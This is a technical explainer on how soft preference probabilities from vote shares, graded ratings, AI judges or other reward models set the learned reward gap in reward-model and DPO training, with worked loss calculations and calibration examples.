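# Soft preference probabilities in reward-model and DPO training: interpolated labels, margins and the learned reward gap

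## Preference pairs, the reward gap and the hard-label loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgements of the models' responses. Developers use it because people can often recognise a good response without being able to write down what makes it good. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice make up a preference pair.

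Training can use these pairs in two ways. In the older method, developers fit a reward model, which is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for a prompt and a response. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the assistant towards responses with high reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Both methods usually minimise the same loss function, which uses only a hard label recording which response won.

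Annotators often supply more than a binary choice. Seven people out of ten may have chosen response A, or one person may have marked A as only "slightly better". Researchers have proposed several ways to include this information in the loss, which differ mainly in how large a reward gap the model learns. All of them modify the hard-label loss, so this section describes that loss first.

### The Bradley-Terry model

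The link between rewards and verdicts comes from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Each item has a positive strength s, and a judge prefers A to B with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of an unrestricted score, s = e^r, and dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ), where Δ = r(A) − r(B).

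Δ is the reward gap and σ is the sigmoid function. Many papers call Δ the "reward margin", which is easy to confuse with the fixed margin that some losses subtract from it. A gap of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a gap of 2 to 0.88 and a gap of 5 to 0.993. The inverse function, logit(p) = log(p/(1−p)), turns a probability back into a gap, so Δ is the log odds that A wins. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, also interprets the difference between its reward model's two outputs as log odds.

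Preference probabilities depend only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other response's reward.

The sigmoid also depends on an assumption about noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one in which the difference between two scores is random. If that difference follows a logistic distribution centred on the true difference in quality, the probability that A scores higher is σ(Δ). Under Bradley-Terry, how much better A is therefore determines how reliably people choose it, and vice versa, so a tiny improvement that everybody notices has to receive a large gap.

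### The loss and its slope

To fit the rewards, one chooses them so that the recorded verdicts are as probable as possible. Maximising the probability of the data is equivalent to minimising its negative logarithm, and for a pair that A won this gives the hard-label loss:

L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)).

The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is

dL/dΔ = −σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) / σ(Δ) = −(1 − σ(Δ)).

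The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), where 1 − σ(Δ) is the model's probability for the opposite of the labeled preference. The slope is −0.881 at Δ = −2, where the model is confidently wrong, −0.5 at Δ = 0, −0.119 at Δ = 2 and −0.007 at Δ = 5. It quickly approaches zero but always stays negative, so every gradient descent step on this pair, taken alone, widens the gap.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters is −(1 − σ(Δ)) times the difference between the gradients of r(A) and r(B). A new loss function can change only the first factor, because the second depends on the network.

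### The same loss in DPO

DPO reaches the identical formula from the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF. That stage looks for a policy π (the usual name for the language model in training) that earns high reward without drifting far from a frozen reference model π_ref, normally a copy of the model from before this stage. It maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y sampled from the policy π, and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving the policy away from π_ref.

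This problem has an exact solution. Put both terms inside one average and divide by −β, and the task becomes minimising the average of log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β))]. The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1 over all possible responses, but dividing it by its sum, Z, makes it one. What remains is a KL divergence plus a constant. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

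π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Computing Z would mean summing over every response the model could write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoided this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The first term is the implicit reward, and the gap between A and B becomes

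Δ = β [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))].

Substituting this Δ into −log σ(Δ) gives the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, some policy's implicit reward can represent any set of preferences that a reward function can represent under Bradley-Terry.

A formula written in Δ therefore applies to both reward models and DPO. In DPO, each step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, scaled by β(1 − σ(Δ)). When Rafailov and colleagues removed the factor 1 − σ(Δ), the language model could degenerate. The policy normally starts as a copy of the reference model, so every pair starts at Δ = 0, where the loss has a slope of −0.5, whichever response the reference model favours.

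Δ determines the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, but not either probability on its own. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert points out that the gap can widen while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose β = 0.1, and the log-probability of the chosen response A falls by 5 while that of the rejected response B falls by 25. The gap grows by 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the loss falls even though A has become less likely.

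### What the size of the gap does to the policy

Dividing the formula for the best policy at A by the same formula at B gives

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × e^(Δ/β).

Training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(Δ/β). In DPO this holds throughout training, because it restates the definition of the implicit reward. With a separate reward model, it holds for the policy that reinforcement learning would reach at the optimum.

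Because of the exponent, even moderate reward gaps have a large effect on the odds. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds by about 4,800, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by nearly 500 million. These factors apply to whole responses; spread over 200 tokens, a factor of 4,800 is about 4 per cent per token. Still, two losses that give the same winner for every pair can produce very different policies if their gaps differ in size.

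A gap can also be too small to correct the reference model's ranking. If the reference model favours B by odds of 22,000 to 1, raising A's relative odds by a factor of 4,800 leaves the trained policy favouring B by nearly 5 to 1, although the implicit reward ranks A first. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves a similar result for IPO, a variant of DPO that uses a squared-error loss to fit every pair to the same fixed gap. A policy can reach zero IPO loss and still rank a pair wrongly if the reference model's bias towards the loser exceeds that gap.

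Pairwise accuracy, the standard measure of a reward model, is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher reward, so it depends only on the sign of the reward gap Δ, not its size. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) contrast it with reward variance, the variance of the reward over responses sampled from the current policy. This variance equals half the average squared gap between two responses drawn independently from the policy. They prove that the time policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If every gap shrinks tenfold, the variance falls a hundredfold and this lower bound rises by a factor of about 4.6.

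They also show that training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training it with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This second theorem assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response. Still, experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the general link between variance and training speed.

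Only the ratio Δ/β enters the policy, so doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β. Razin and colleagues normalise rewards before comparing models for a similar reason. A loss that shrinks all gaps by the same factor has the same effect as a larger β. The more interesting losses change the gaps of some pairs relative to others.

### When every label points the same way

When a pair has one label or several, all favouring A, the loss keeps falling towards zero as Δ grows but never reaches it, so no finite gap is optimal.

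The gap grows slowly, however. If gradient descent moved Δ directly, in very small steps starting from zero, Δ would grow at the rate 1/(1 + e^Δ) and satisfy Δ + e^Δ = t + 1, where t is the training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). Reaching a gap of 2 would take about 8 units of time, a gap of 5 would take 152 and a gap of 10 would take about 22,000. The gap when training stops therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as much as on what the annotators reported.

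Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty can fail to keep the policy near the reference model. If people always prefer A to B, Bradley-Terry requires an infinite reward gap. By the odds formula, the optimal policy then never produces B, whatever the value of β.

β still limits the odds factor when the preference probability is below 1. At a probability of 0.99, the factor is 99 for β = 1 and only 2.5 for β = 5. As the probability approaches 1, it takes a larger β to hold the factor to the same size, and at exactly 1 no β is large enough.

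Truly unanimous preferences may be rare, but training uses sampled labels rather than the true probabilities, so preferences can look deterministic when they are not. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 0.8 for A, where all the labels may favour A if there are only a few. With three independent labels, this happens 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). With one label per pair, the data always look deterministic, in one direction or the other.

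Their experiments support the argument on toy problems, with no prompts, no language model and a free parameter for each action. They gave DPO three possible actions and one label for each of the three pairs, consistent with a single ranking, and trained for 18,000 steps. The policy converged on the top action at every regularisation strength they tried. These results confirm what the loss does when nothing else interferes, but they do not show how close a real network would come to the same outcome.

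### What keeps gaps finite in practice

Disagreement between labels is the most direct restraint on the reward gap. If some labels on a pair favour A and others favour B, they push the gap in opposite directions, and it settles where they balance.

Labels on different pairs can also conflict. Suppose A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each. The three reward gaps must sum to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once, so they cannot all be positive. The loss is lowest when all three are zero, even though each label by itself would push its gap to infinity. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting rewards depend on the distribution from which the compared responses were drawn. Adding comparisons with C can therefore change the gap between A and B.

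In a real network, pairs are also coupled because they share the same parameters. A step that raises the reward of one polite, detailed answer raises the reward of others like it, including some that lost their own comparisons. The loss therefore pulls each pair towards the optimal gap derived for it in isolation, but a trained network will usually only approximate that gap. The approximation is worst for pairs with p close to 0 or 1. The slope of the logit is 1/(p(1−p)), so a small error in the estimated probability shifts the gap about 25 times as much at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds the same term in its bound on the estimation error and recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

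Early stopping is another way to limit overfitting, and Lambert describes a single pass over the data as the most common practice for reward models for this reason. The InstructGPT team still saw overfitting within one pass when it shuffled its comparisons into the dataset as though they were independent. Its annotators had ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields up to 36 closely related pairs. The team instead put all the comparisons from a prompt into a single batch element.

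Azar and colleagues argue that such restraints make the older, two-stage method safer than DPO. In practice a reward model underfits, so its gaps stay finite and the KL penalty in the second stage still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model to provide this protection by underfitting. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how developers train reward models, not on a difference between the losses. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) observes that a target probability of 1 requires an infinite gap in reward modelling as well, and *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists preference probabilities that converge to 1 among the common failures of Bradley-Terry reward models. The two-stage method would lose its advantage if the reward model were trained for long enough on one-sided pairs.

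### Seven annotators out of ten

The same example applies to all the losses below. Ten annotators compare responses A and B to the same prompt. Seven prefer A and three prefer B.

Suppose first that the dataset keeps all ten verdicts as separate hard labels. The total loss is

−7 log σ(Δ) − 3 log σ(−Δ).

When seven of ten hard labels favour one response and three favour the other, the slope of the total loss with respect to the reward gap Δ is −7(1 − σ(Δ)) + 3σ(Δ) = 10σ(Δ) − 7. This is zero when σ(Δ) = 0.7, so the optimal gap is logit(0.7) = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The loss curves upwards everywhere, so this is its only minimum. The ten hard labels together therefore determine a degree of preference, although no annotator supplied one.

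If the developers instead take a majority vote and store the single label "A won", the loss is −log σ(Δ), which has no finite optimum. A vote of six to four or ten to nil would have produced the same training signal. The table compares the two treatments, averaging the slope over the ten labels so that the figures are on the same scale.

| Gap Δ | Probability σ(Δ) | Slope, one majority label | Average slope, ten labels | Odds factor e^(Δ/β) at β = 0.1 |
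|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0 | about 4,800 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.119 | +0.181 | about 490 million |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 | +0.293 | about 5 × 10²¹ |

Training widens the gap when the slope of the loss is negative and narrows it when the slope is positive. At Δ = 0.85, the slope averaged over the ten labels is zero, while the slope under the majority label is still more than half as steep as at Δ = 0. At Δ = 2, training on the ten labels narrows the gap, while training on the majority label still widens it. The average loss over the ten labels is 0.73 there, higher than the 0.69 of a model with no preference (Δ = 0), because overconfidence increases the loss on the three dissenting labels. The loss under the majority label is 0.13 at Δ = 2 and keeps falling as Δ grows.

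A third option is to store the verdict of one annotator chosen at random from the ten. For this pair alone, the optimal gap is again infinite, positive with probability 0.7 and negative with probability 0.3. The network can still learn a gap near 0.85, but only if the dataset contains many similar pairs with a similar split of opinion and it generalises across them enough for their conflicting labels to offset one another. A network flexible enough to memorise each pair separately would learn a large gap for every pair, with the wrong sign about three times in ten.

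## Where a preference probability comes from and what it measures

Developers can store a soft label p, the probability that A beats B, with the pair instead of ten separate votes. A loss that fits the model's probability σ(Δ) to p is lowest when the reward gap Δ equals logit(p), so a p of 0.7 gives the same gap of 0.85 as the seven-to-three vote. Any error in p therefore changes the gap the model is trained toward. The learned gap also reflects whatever p measures, and the usual ways of obtaining p measure different things.

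### Counting votes

The most direct source of a preference probability is a panel of annotators. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), which proposes a variant of DPO for soft labels, defines p as an estimate of the true preference probability. In the simplest case, p is the fraction of votes for A.

Small panels give rough estimates of a preference probability. If 70 per cent of all possible annotators prefer A, the share in a sample of ten has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.145. One standard error either side of 0.7 covers shares from 0.555 to 0.845, which correspond to reward gaps from 0.22 to 1.70.

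Unanimous panels cause a worse problem, because a share of 1 makes the optimal gap infinite, as a hard label does. A standard fix in statistics is to add one imaginary vote to each side before computing the share. Larger unanimous panels then produce larger gaps. A 10–0 vote gives a share of 11/12 and a gap of 2.40, while a 3–0 vote gives a share of 4/5 and a gap of 1.39.

### Converting ratings with a table

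A single annotator can grade how strongly they prefer one response instead of only choosing it. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model trained on four grades of preference, each with its own target probability. The last column below shows the reward gap that corresponds to each probability.

| Grade of the preferred response | Target p | Optimal gap, logit(p) |
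|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The evenly spaced probabilities produce unevenly spaced optimal reward gaps. Moving from "better" to "significantly better" adds 1.21 to the gap, while moving from "negligibly better" to "slightly better" adds 0.48. The table also limits the optimal gap to 2.94, however strong the annotator's preference is.

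Gunter and colleagues at Apple call the targets hyperparameters, meaning settings that developers choose rather than measure. A rating of "slightly better" does not imply that three in four people would agree with it. Developers could check by showing pairs with that rating to new annotators and counting how often they pick the same winner. If they did so only 60 per cent of the time, the target should be 0.60 and the reward gap 0.41. The Apple team says its loss worked better than the margin loss Meta used for Llama 2, but gives no figures.

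### Reading probabilities from an AI judge

Developers can also ask a language model which response is better and compute p from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did this with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. Their prompt contained the task, the two candidate responses and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They then extracted the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and applied a softmax, which exponentiates both numbers and divides each by their sum:

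p = e^ℓ₁ / (e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₂) = σ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

The logit of p is therefore the difference between the two log-probabilities. Lee and colleagues trained their reward model on the resulting soft labels, such as 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other.

They also found that the order of the responses affected the judge's choice, especially with smaller judges. To reduce this position bias, they queried the judge twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and averaged the two probabilities for the same response.

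Averaging the probabilities from the two orders can understate a preference when the position bias is strong. Suppose A's quality adds 1 to the log-probability difference in A's favour, and coming first adds 3 in favour of the first response. With A first, the difference is 4 and p is 0.98. With B first, the difference is −2 and p is 0.12. The average p is 0.55, which gives a gap of only 0.20. Averaging the log-probability differences instead would cancel the bias exactly in this example, leaving a gap of 1 and a p of 0.73. An averaged p of 0.55 may therefore come from a judge that rated the responses nearly equal, or from one that mostly favoured whichever came first. Developers can tell these cases apart only if they keep the p from each order.

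In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) list two other ways to get a soft label from a judge: asking it for a numerical score, or repeating the question and averaging the verdicts. They used the second method, with ten verdicts per pair, for a dataset on allocating calls to mothers in a health programme. The ten verdicts come from one model rather than ten annotators, so the average measures how much that model's answer varies between runs, which need not match how much people disagree.

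### Borrowing another reward model's scores

If a reward model already exists, its scores s(A) and s(B) give

p = σ((s(A) − s(B)) / T),

where T is a positive number that sets the scale. A score difference of 2 becomes 0.98 with T = 0.5, 0.88 with T = 1 and 0.73 with T = 2.

Since the logit is the inverse of the sigmoid, the optimal gap for the new model is exactly (s(A) − s(B)) / T. The new model learns to copy the old model's gaps, including its mistakes. Lee and colleagues describe training on AI labels as a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Their description fits this case even more closely.

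Setting T = 1 assumes that the old model's gaps are correct log odds. That is doubtful if the model learned from one hard label per pair, since the size of its gaps then depends partly on how long training lasted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends Platt scaling, which fits a scale a and an offset b on held-out data so that σ(a·r + b) matches the observed quality of a response with reward r. The offset cancels in the difference between two responses' scores, so a pairwise comparison needs only the scale a, which replaces 1/T. The guide also warns that the right conversion varies with the prompt. A score that indicates high quality for a coding answer may mean less for a short story, and a single fitted scale cannot be right for both.

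### Four quantities with one symbol

Suppose ten annotators all find A slightly better than B, each is 99 per cent sure, and the labelling software records the wrong response 2 per cent of the time. This pair could have four different values of p, depending on whether p measures agreement among the annotators, each annotator's confidence, the accuracy of the recorded label or how much better A is.

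| What p measures | Value of p | Optimal gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who prefer A | 1 | infinite |
| An annotator's confidence that A is better | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| Probability that the record is correct | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| Strength of preference, by Apple's table | 0.75 | 1.10 |

All four values favour A, but at β = 0.1 a gap of 1.10 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 59,000, while a gap of 4.60 multiplies them by about 10²⁰.

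The share of annotators who prefer a response and the strength of their preferences can favour different responses. Suppose that six annotators find A slightly better and four find B significantly better. Using the share as the preference probability gives 0.6 for A and a reward gap of 0.41. Converting each rating with Apple's table and then averaging gives (6 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.47 and a gap of −0.12, which favours B. The first calculation counts every annotator equally, while the second gives more weight to strong opinions. The loss function does not determine which to use, so developers have to choose on other grounds.

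When a language model labels preferences, its confidence that most people prefer a response is easy to mistake for the share of people who prefer it. A good judge could be almost certain that most people prefer A and still expect three in ten to disagree. The question "Which response is better?" does not specify whether the token probability for A should be near 0.99, the judge's confidence, or near 0.7, the share it expects to prefer A.

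Recording errors need separate treatment because they hide a preference that exists. Kim and colleagues keep the two apart in their experiments. They take a true preference probability p* from a reward model and mix in flipped labels at a rate ε:

p = (1 − ε)p* + ε(1 − p*).

With p* = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, this gives p = 0.66, and the optimal gap falls from 2.20 to 0.66. Error-free labels from a population that splits 66 to 34 would give the same p. A gap of 0.66 is right for that population but too small when p comes from flipped labels, in which case a developer who knows ε can correct it. Flip rates above 0.5 reverse the preference. Kim and colleagues tested two rates, and the higher one, 0.6, turns a p* of 0.9 into a p of 0.42.

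### When a share reveals a strength

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of people who prefer A and the strength of the preference determine each other. A developer who accepts the model can count votes and calculate the strength from them, or ask for the strength and convert it into a share, as in Apple's table.

A vote share can be converted to a preference strength only because the Bradley-Terry model treats judgements of every pair as equally noisy. Let u be the quality difference a careful expert would find, and let n be the spread of the noise in ordinary people's judgements of that pair. The share is then σ(u/n), and its logit is u/n. We can estimate this ratio from votes alone, but not u and n separately. Bradley-Terry sets n to 1 for all pairs, so the logit of the share equals the strength u.

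This assumption fails for the following two hypothetical pairs. In the first, the responses are identical except that B contains a spelling mistake. The difference is small but easy to see, with u = 0.5 and n = 0.1, so 99.3 per cent of people choose A and the logit is 5. In the second, B gives medical advice with a dangerous error that most annotators miss. Here u = 5 and n = 5, so only 73 per cent choose A and the logit is 1. A reward model trained on these shares would learn a gap five times as large for the spelling mistake as for the medical error, although the medical error is ten times as serious.

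Any fixed rising curve would let us convert between share and strength. If the noise followed a normal distribution with the same spread for every pair, a share of 0.99 would imply a strength 4.4 times that implied by a share of 0.7. Under Bradley-Terry, which uses the logit, the ratio is 5.4. A loss built on the sigmoid therefore recovers strengths in the right proportions only if Bradley-Terry holds.

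### Calibrating the judge

A judge is calibrated if A wins 80 per cent of the pairs to which it assigns p = 0.8, and likewise for every other value. Suppose the judge's logits are all k times too large, so that it outputs p = σ(kz) for a pair whose correct logit is z. The optimal gap Δ is then also k times too large. Since the policy depends on the gap only through Δ/β, training on these labels has the same effect as dividing β by k.

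The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a number T that makes the probabilities match observed frequencies on held-out data. The fitted temperature is an estimate of k. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found a best temperature of 3.3 for Google's Gemma 3 12B on two-option factual questions. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0 for general-purpose language models acting as content moderators. Neither task involves preferences between responses, but the values show how large k can be. At k = 3.3, a correct probability of 0.7 becomes 0.94 and the gap grows from 0.85 to 2.80. With β = 0.1, the odds factor rises from about 4,800 to more than a trillion.

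Accuracy cannot reveal this error, because temperature scaling leaves every p on the same side of 0.5. *Safety-Flag* therefore recommends evaluating calibration separately from the ranking of errors. Lee and colleagues rounded each soft label to 0 or 1 before measuring their judge's agreement with people, so their result does not show whether a label of 0.6 should have been 0.6. For summaries, they also used only examples on which the human annotators had been highly confident.

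A single factor k is often too simple. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the observed results on 490 pairs with a judge's token probabilities and with the probabilities the judge wrote out when asked.

| Range of p | Mean token probability | A won | Mean written probability | A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
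| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8–1 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

In the top range, the token probabilities imply a logit of 3.89, but the results correspond to a logit of 0.45, so k is about 8.7. In the bottom range, k is about 4.3. Between those ranges, A won more often when the mean p was 0.31 than when it was 0.69, and no positive temperature can correct a reversed order. The written probabilities were more accurate, with a mean error of 0.12 over the five ranges compared with 0.27 for the token probabilities, but they were also well off at 0.69.

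*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a study of combining noisy judges, likewise found that temperature scaling could not correct errors that differ between the two sides. It recommends Platt scaling, which adds an offset, when calibration data are scarce. In preference pairs, though, the names A and B are arbitrary, so if a judge needs an offset in favour of A, position bias is a likely cause. Querying the judge with the responses in both orders is then the better first step.

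Different judges may need different corrections. Suppose one judge correctly outputs a p of 0.3 for A, while another should output 0.7 but outputs 0.94 because its k is 3.3. Their average is 0.62, although the calibrated average would be 0.5. One method in *Who can we trust?* (2026) uses human judgements to fit a separate temperature for every judge and every aspect of quality before combining the verdicts in a Bradley-Terry model.

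The human data used for calibration also determine what p means. If 70 per cent of people prefer A, a judge calibrated against individual votes should output 0.7. A judge calibrated against majority verdicts from large panels should output nearly 1, because the majority would almost always choose A. The second judge is also calibrated, but its p is its confidence that the majority prefers A, so its logit is far too large as an estimate of the logit of the 70 per cent share.

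*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports that its AI judge's labels for popular preference datasets clustered between 0.95 and 1. Those pairs may have had clear winners, or the judge may have been overconfident. The difference matters a great deal in this range because the optimal reward gap rises from 2.94 at a label of 0.95 to infinity at a label of 1.

### Soft and clamped labels in Constitutional AI

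Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges responses against written principles, replacing human labels for harmlessness. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues showed a feedback model a conversation, two responses marked (A) and (B), and a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. They normalised the log-probabilities of the two answers and trained a reward model on the results.

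These soft labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. The team suspected that calibration was the reason, and the feedback model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on a set of evaluation questions. The paper describes the advantage only qualitatively and gives no figure for its size.

The soft labels stopped being useful when the team asked the feedback model to reason step by step before answering. The model usually stated in its reasoning which response was better, so the probability of its final answer was close to 0 or 1 however hard the comparison was. Averaging over several samples of reasoning could have restored a graded label, but would have taken more computation. The step-by-step labels also came from a model already trained with RLHF, whereas the other labels typically came from a model that had only been pretrained, so the reasoning may not fully explain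 the extreme probabilities.

The team instead clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest endpoint. A range of 20 to 80 per cent improved results slightly, and 40 to 60 per cent improved them further, so the team used the narrower range for its main results. Without clamping, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

Clamping does not calibrate a judge. If almost every probability is near 0 or 1, almost every clamped label is exactly 0.4 or 0.6, which again indicates only the winner. Clamping does limit the optimal reward gap to at most logit(0.6) ≈ 0.41. The same reward model was also trained on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so limiting the gaps for harmlessness alone may have given helpfulness more influence over the final reward.

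Lee and colleagues also tried step-by-step reasoning and found that it consistently improved their judge's agreement with people. This doesn't conflict with the experience of Bai and colleagues, because Lee and colleagues measured agreement on rounded labels, and reasoning can help a judge choose the right winner while making its probabilities worse.

### A case in which hard labels did better

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared hard and soft labels for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Each label describes one step rather than a pair of responses. The team had a language model complete the solution eight times from each step. The soft label was the share of completions that reached the right answer. The hard label was 1 if at least one did, and 0 otherwise.

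Hard and soft labels performed about equally well on 3 million training examples. The researchers then kept only the 1.5 million solutions for which these completions and a separate AI judge placed the first error at the same step. On the filtered data, hard labels were substantially better, both for choosing the best of eight solutions and for locating the first wrong step.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. Eight completions give a crude estimate, with a standard error of up to 0.18. More fundamentally, a step is either correct or incorrect, but the share of successful completions measures how often the model reaches the right answer from that step. A correct step in a hard problem might lead to the right answer in only two of eight attempts, giving a soft label of 0.25, while a model might recover from a wrong step in an easy problem in six of eight, giving a label of 0.75.

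Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Performance fell as the team raised the share of successful completions needed to count a step as correct, and it was best when a step counted as wrong only if all eight completions failed. Steps with a low but positive share were therefore mostly correct.

Two features of the experiment may have favoured hard labels. The filter checked the location of the first error, which is what a hard label records, but did not check the soft values. The paper also describes training with cross-entropy loss on hard labels and squared error on soft labels, so the comparison may have changed the loss as well as the labels. The explanation about correctness also does not apply to preferences on which people really disagree, because the reward model should then learn the split, such as 0.7 for a seven-to-three vote.

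## Interpolating the two orderings

The most direct way to use a preference probability is to count each pair in both orders. The loss for "A beats B" gets weight p, and the loss for "B beats A" gets weight 1 − p:

L(Δ) = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).

This is the interpolated loss, which statisticians call binary cross-entropy with a soft target. At p = 1 it is the hard-label loss. At p = 0.7 it equals the average loss over the ten verdicts in the seven-to-three example.

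### The slope and the optimal gap

Because σ(−Δ) = e^(−Δ) σ(Δ), log σ(−Δ) is the same as log σ(Δ) − Δ. Substituting this into the second term lets the two logarithms combine:

L(Δ) = −log σ(Δ) + (1 − p)Δ.

The interpolated loss is therefore the hard-label loss plus a penalty linear in the reward gap. At p = 0.7, the penalty is 0.3 per unit of gap. A gap of 2 gives a hard-label loss of 0.13 and a penalty of 0.60. At a gap of 5, the hard-label loss is almost zero, but the penalty is 1.50.

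The slope follows by adding the charge to the hard-label slope:

dL/dΔ = −(1 − σ(Δ)) + (1 − p) = σ(Δ) − p.

This derivative is the model's probability minus the label. It is zero when σ(Δ) = p, so the optimal gap is logit(p). The second derivative, σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), is always positive, so this is the only minimum.

The loss is smallest when σ(Δ) = p, where it equals −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This is the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable a single vote is. The amount by which the loss exceeds this minimum is the KL divergence from the label's distribution to the model's. A loss of 0.61 is therefore the best possible on a pair with p = 0.7 but poor on a pair with p = 0.95.

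| Label p | Optimal gap | Minimum loss | Slope at Δ = 0 | Slope at Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | +0.493 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.688 | −0.05 | +0.443 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.611 | −0.20 | +0.293 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.325 | −0.40 | +0.093 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.199 | −0.45 | +0.043 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 | −0.50 | −0.007 |

### Pairs past their optimum and pairs with no preference

If training on other pairs widens a soft-labelled pair's reward gap beyond its optimum, the next step on that pair narrows the gap, whereas a step on a hard-labelled pair never does.

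Confident labels restrain the gap only weakly. Since σ(Δ) cannot exceed 1, the slope above the optimum is always less than 1 − p. At a gap of 5, a pair with p = 0.95 has a slope of +0.043, about a seventh of the slope for p = 0.7.

A pair with p = 0.5 has an optimal gap of zero, and the loss rises as the gap moves away from zero in either direction. Including ties in the data therefore trains the model to score the two responses equally, which leaving them out does not do.

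*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* criticises this behaviour in DPO, arguing that balancing the likelihoods of two equally good answers is an unnecessary update. In DPO, though, a gap of zero means equal implicit rewards, not equal likelihoods. If the reference model makes A 20 times as likely as B, a policy with Δ = 0 does too. DPO normally starts from the reference model, so a tied pair produces no gradient at the first step and only resists later changes to the odds.

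Whether that resistance helps depends on why the label is 0.5. If people split evenly, equal rewards are correct under Bradley-Terry. If 0.5 came from a judge that always chose the first response shown, the responses may differ a great deal, and dropping the pair would be better.

### Why a vote share gives a steadier gradient than single votes

Suppose the ten verdicts are separate rows in the dataset and each training step draws one. A row with label Z, which is 1 or 0, has the slope σ(Δ) − Z. At Δ = 0, the slope is −0.5 for seven rows and +0.5 for the other three, an average of −0.2. A single row with p = 0.7 has a slope of −0.2 every time it is drawn at Δ = 0.

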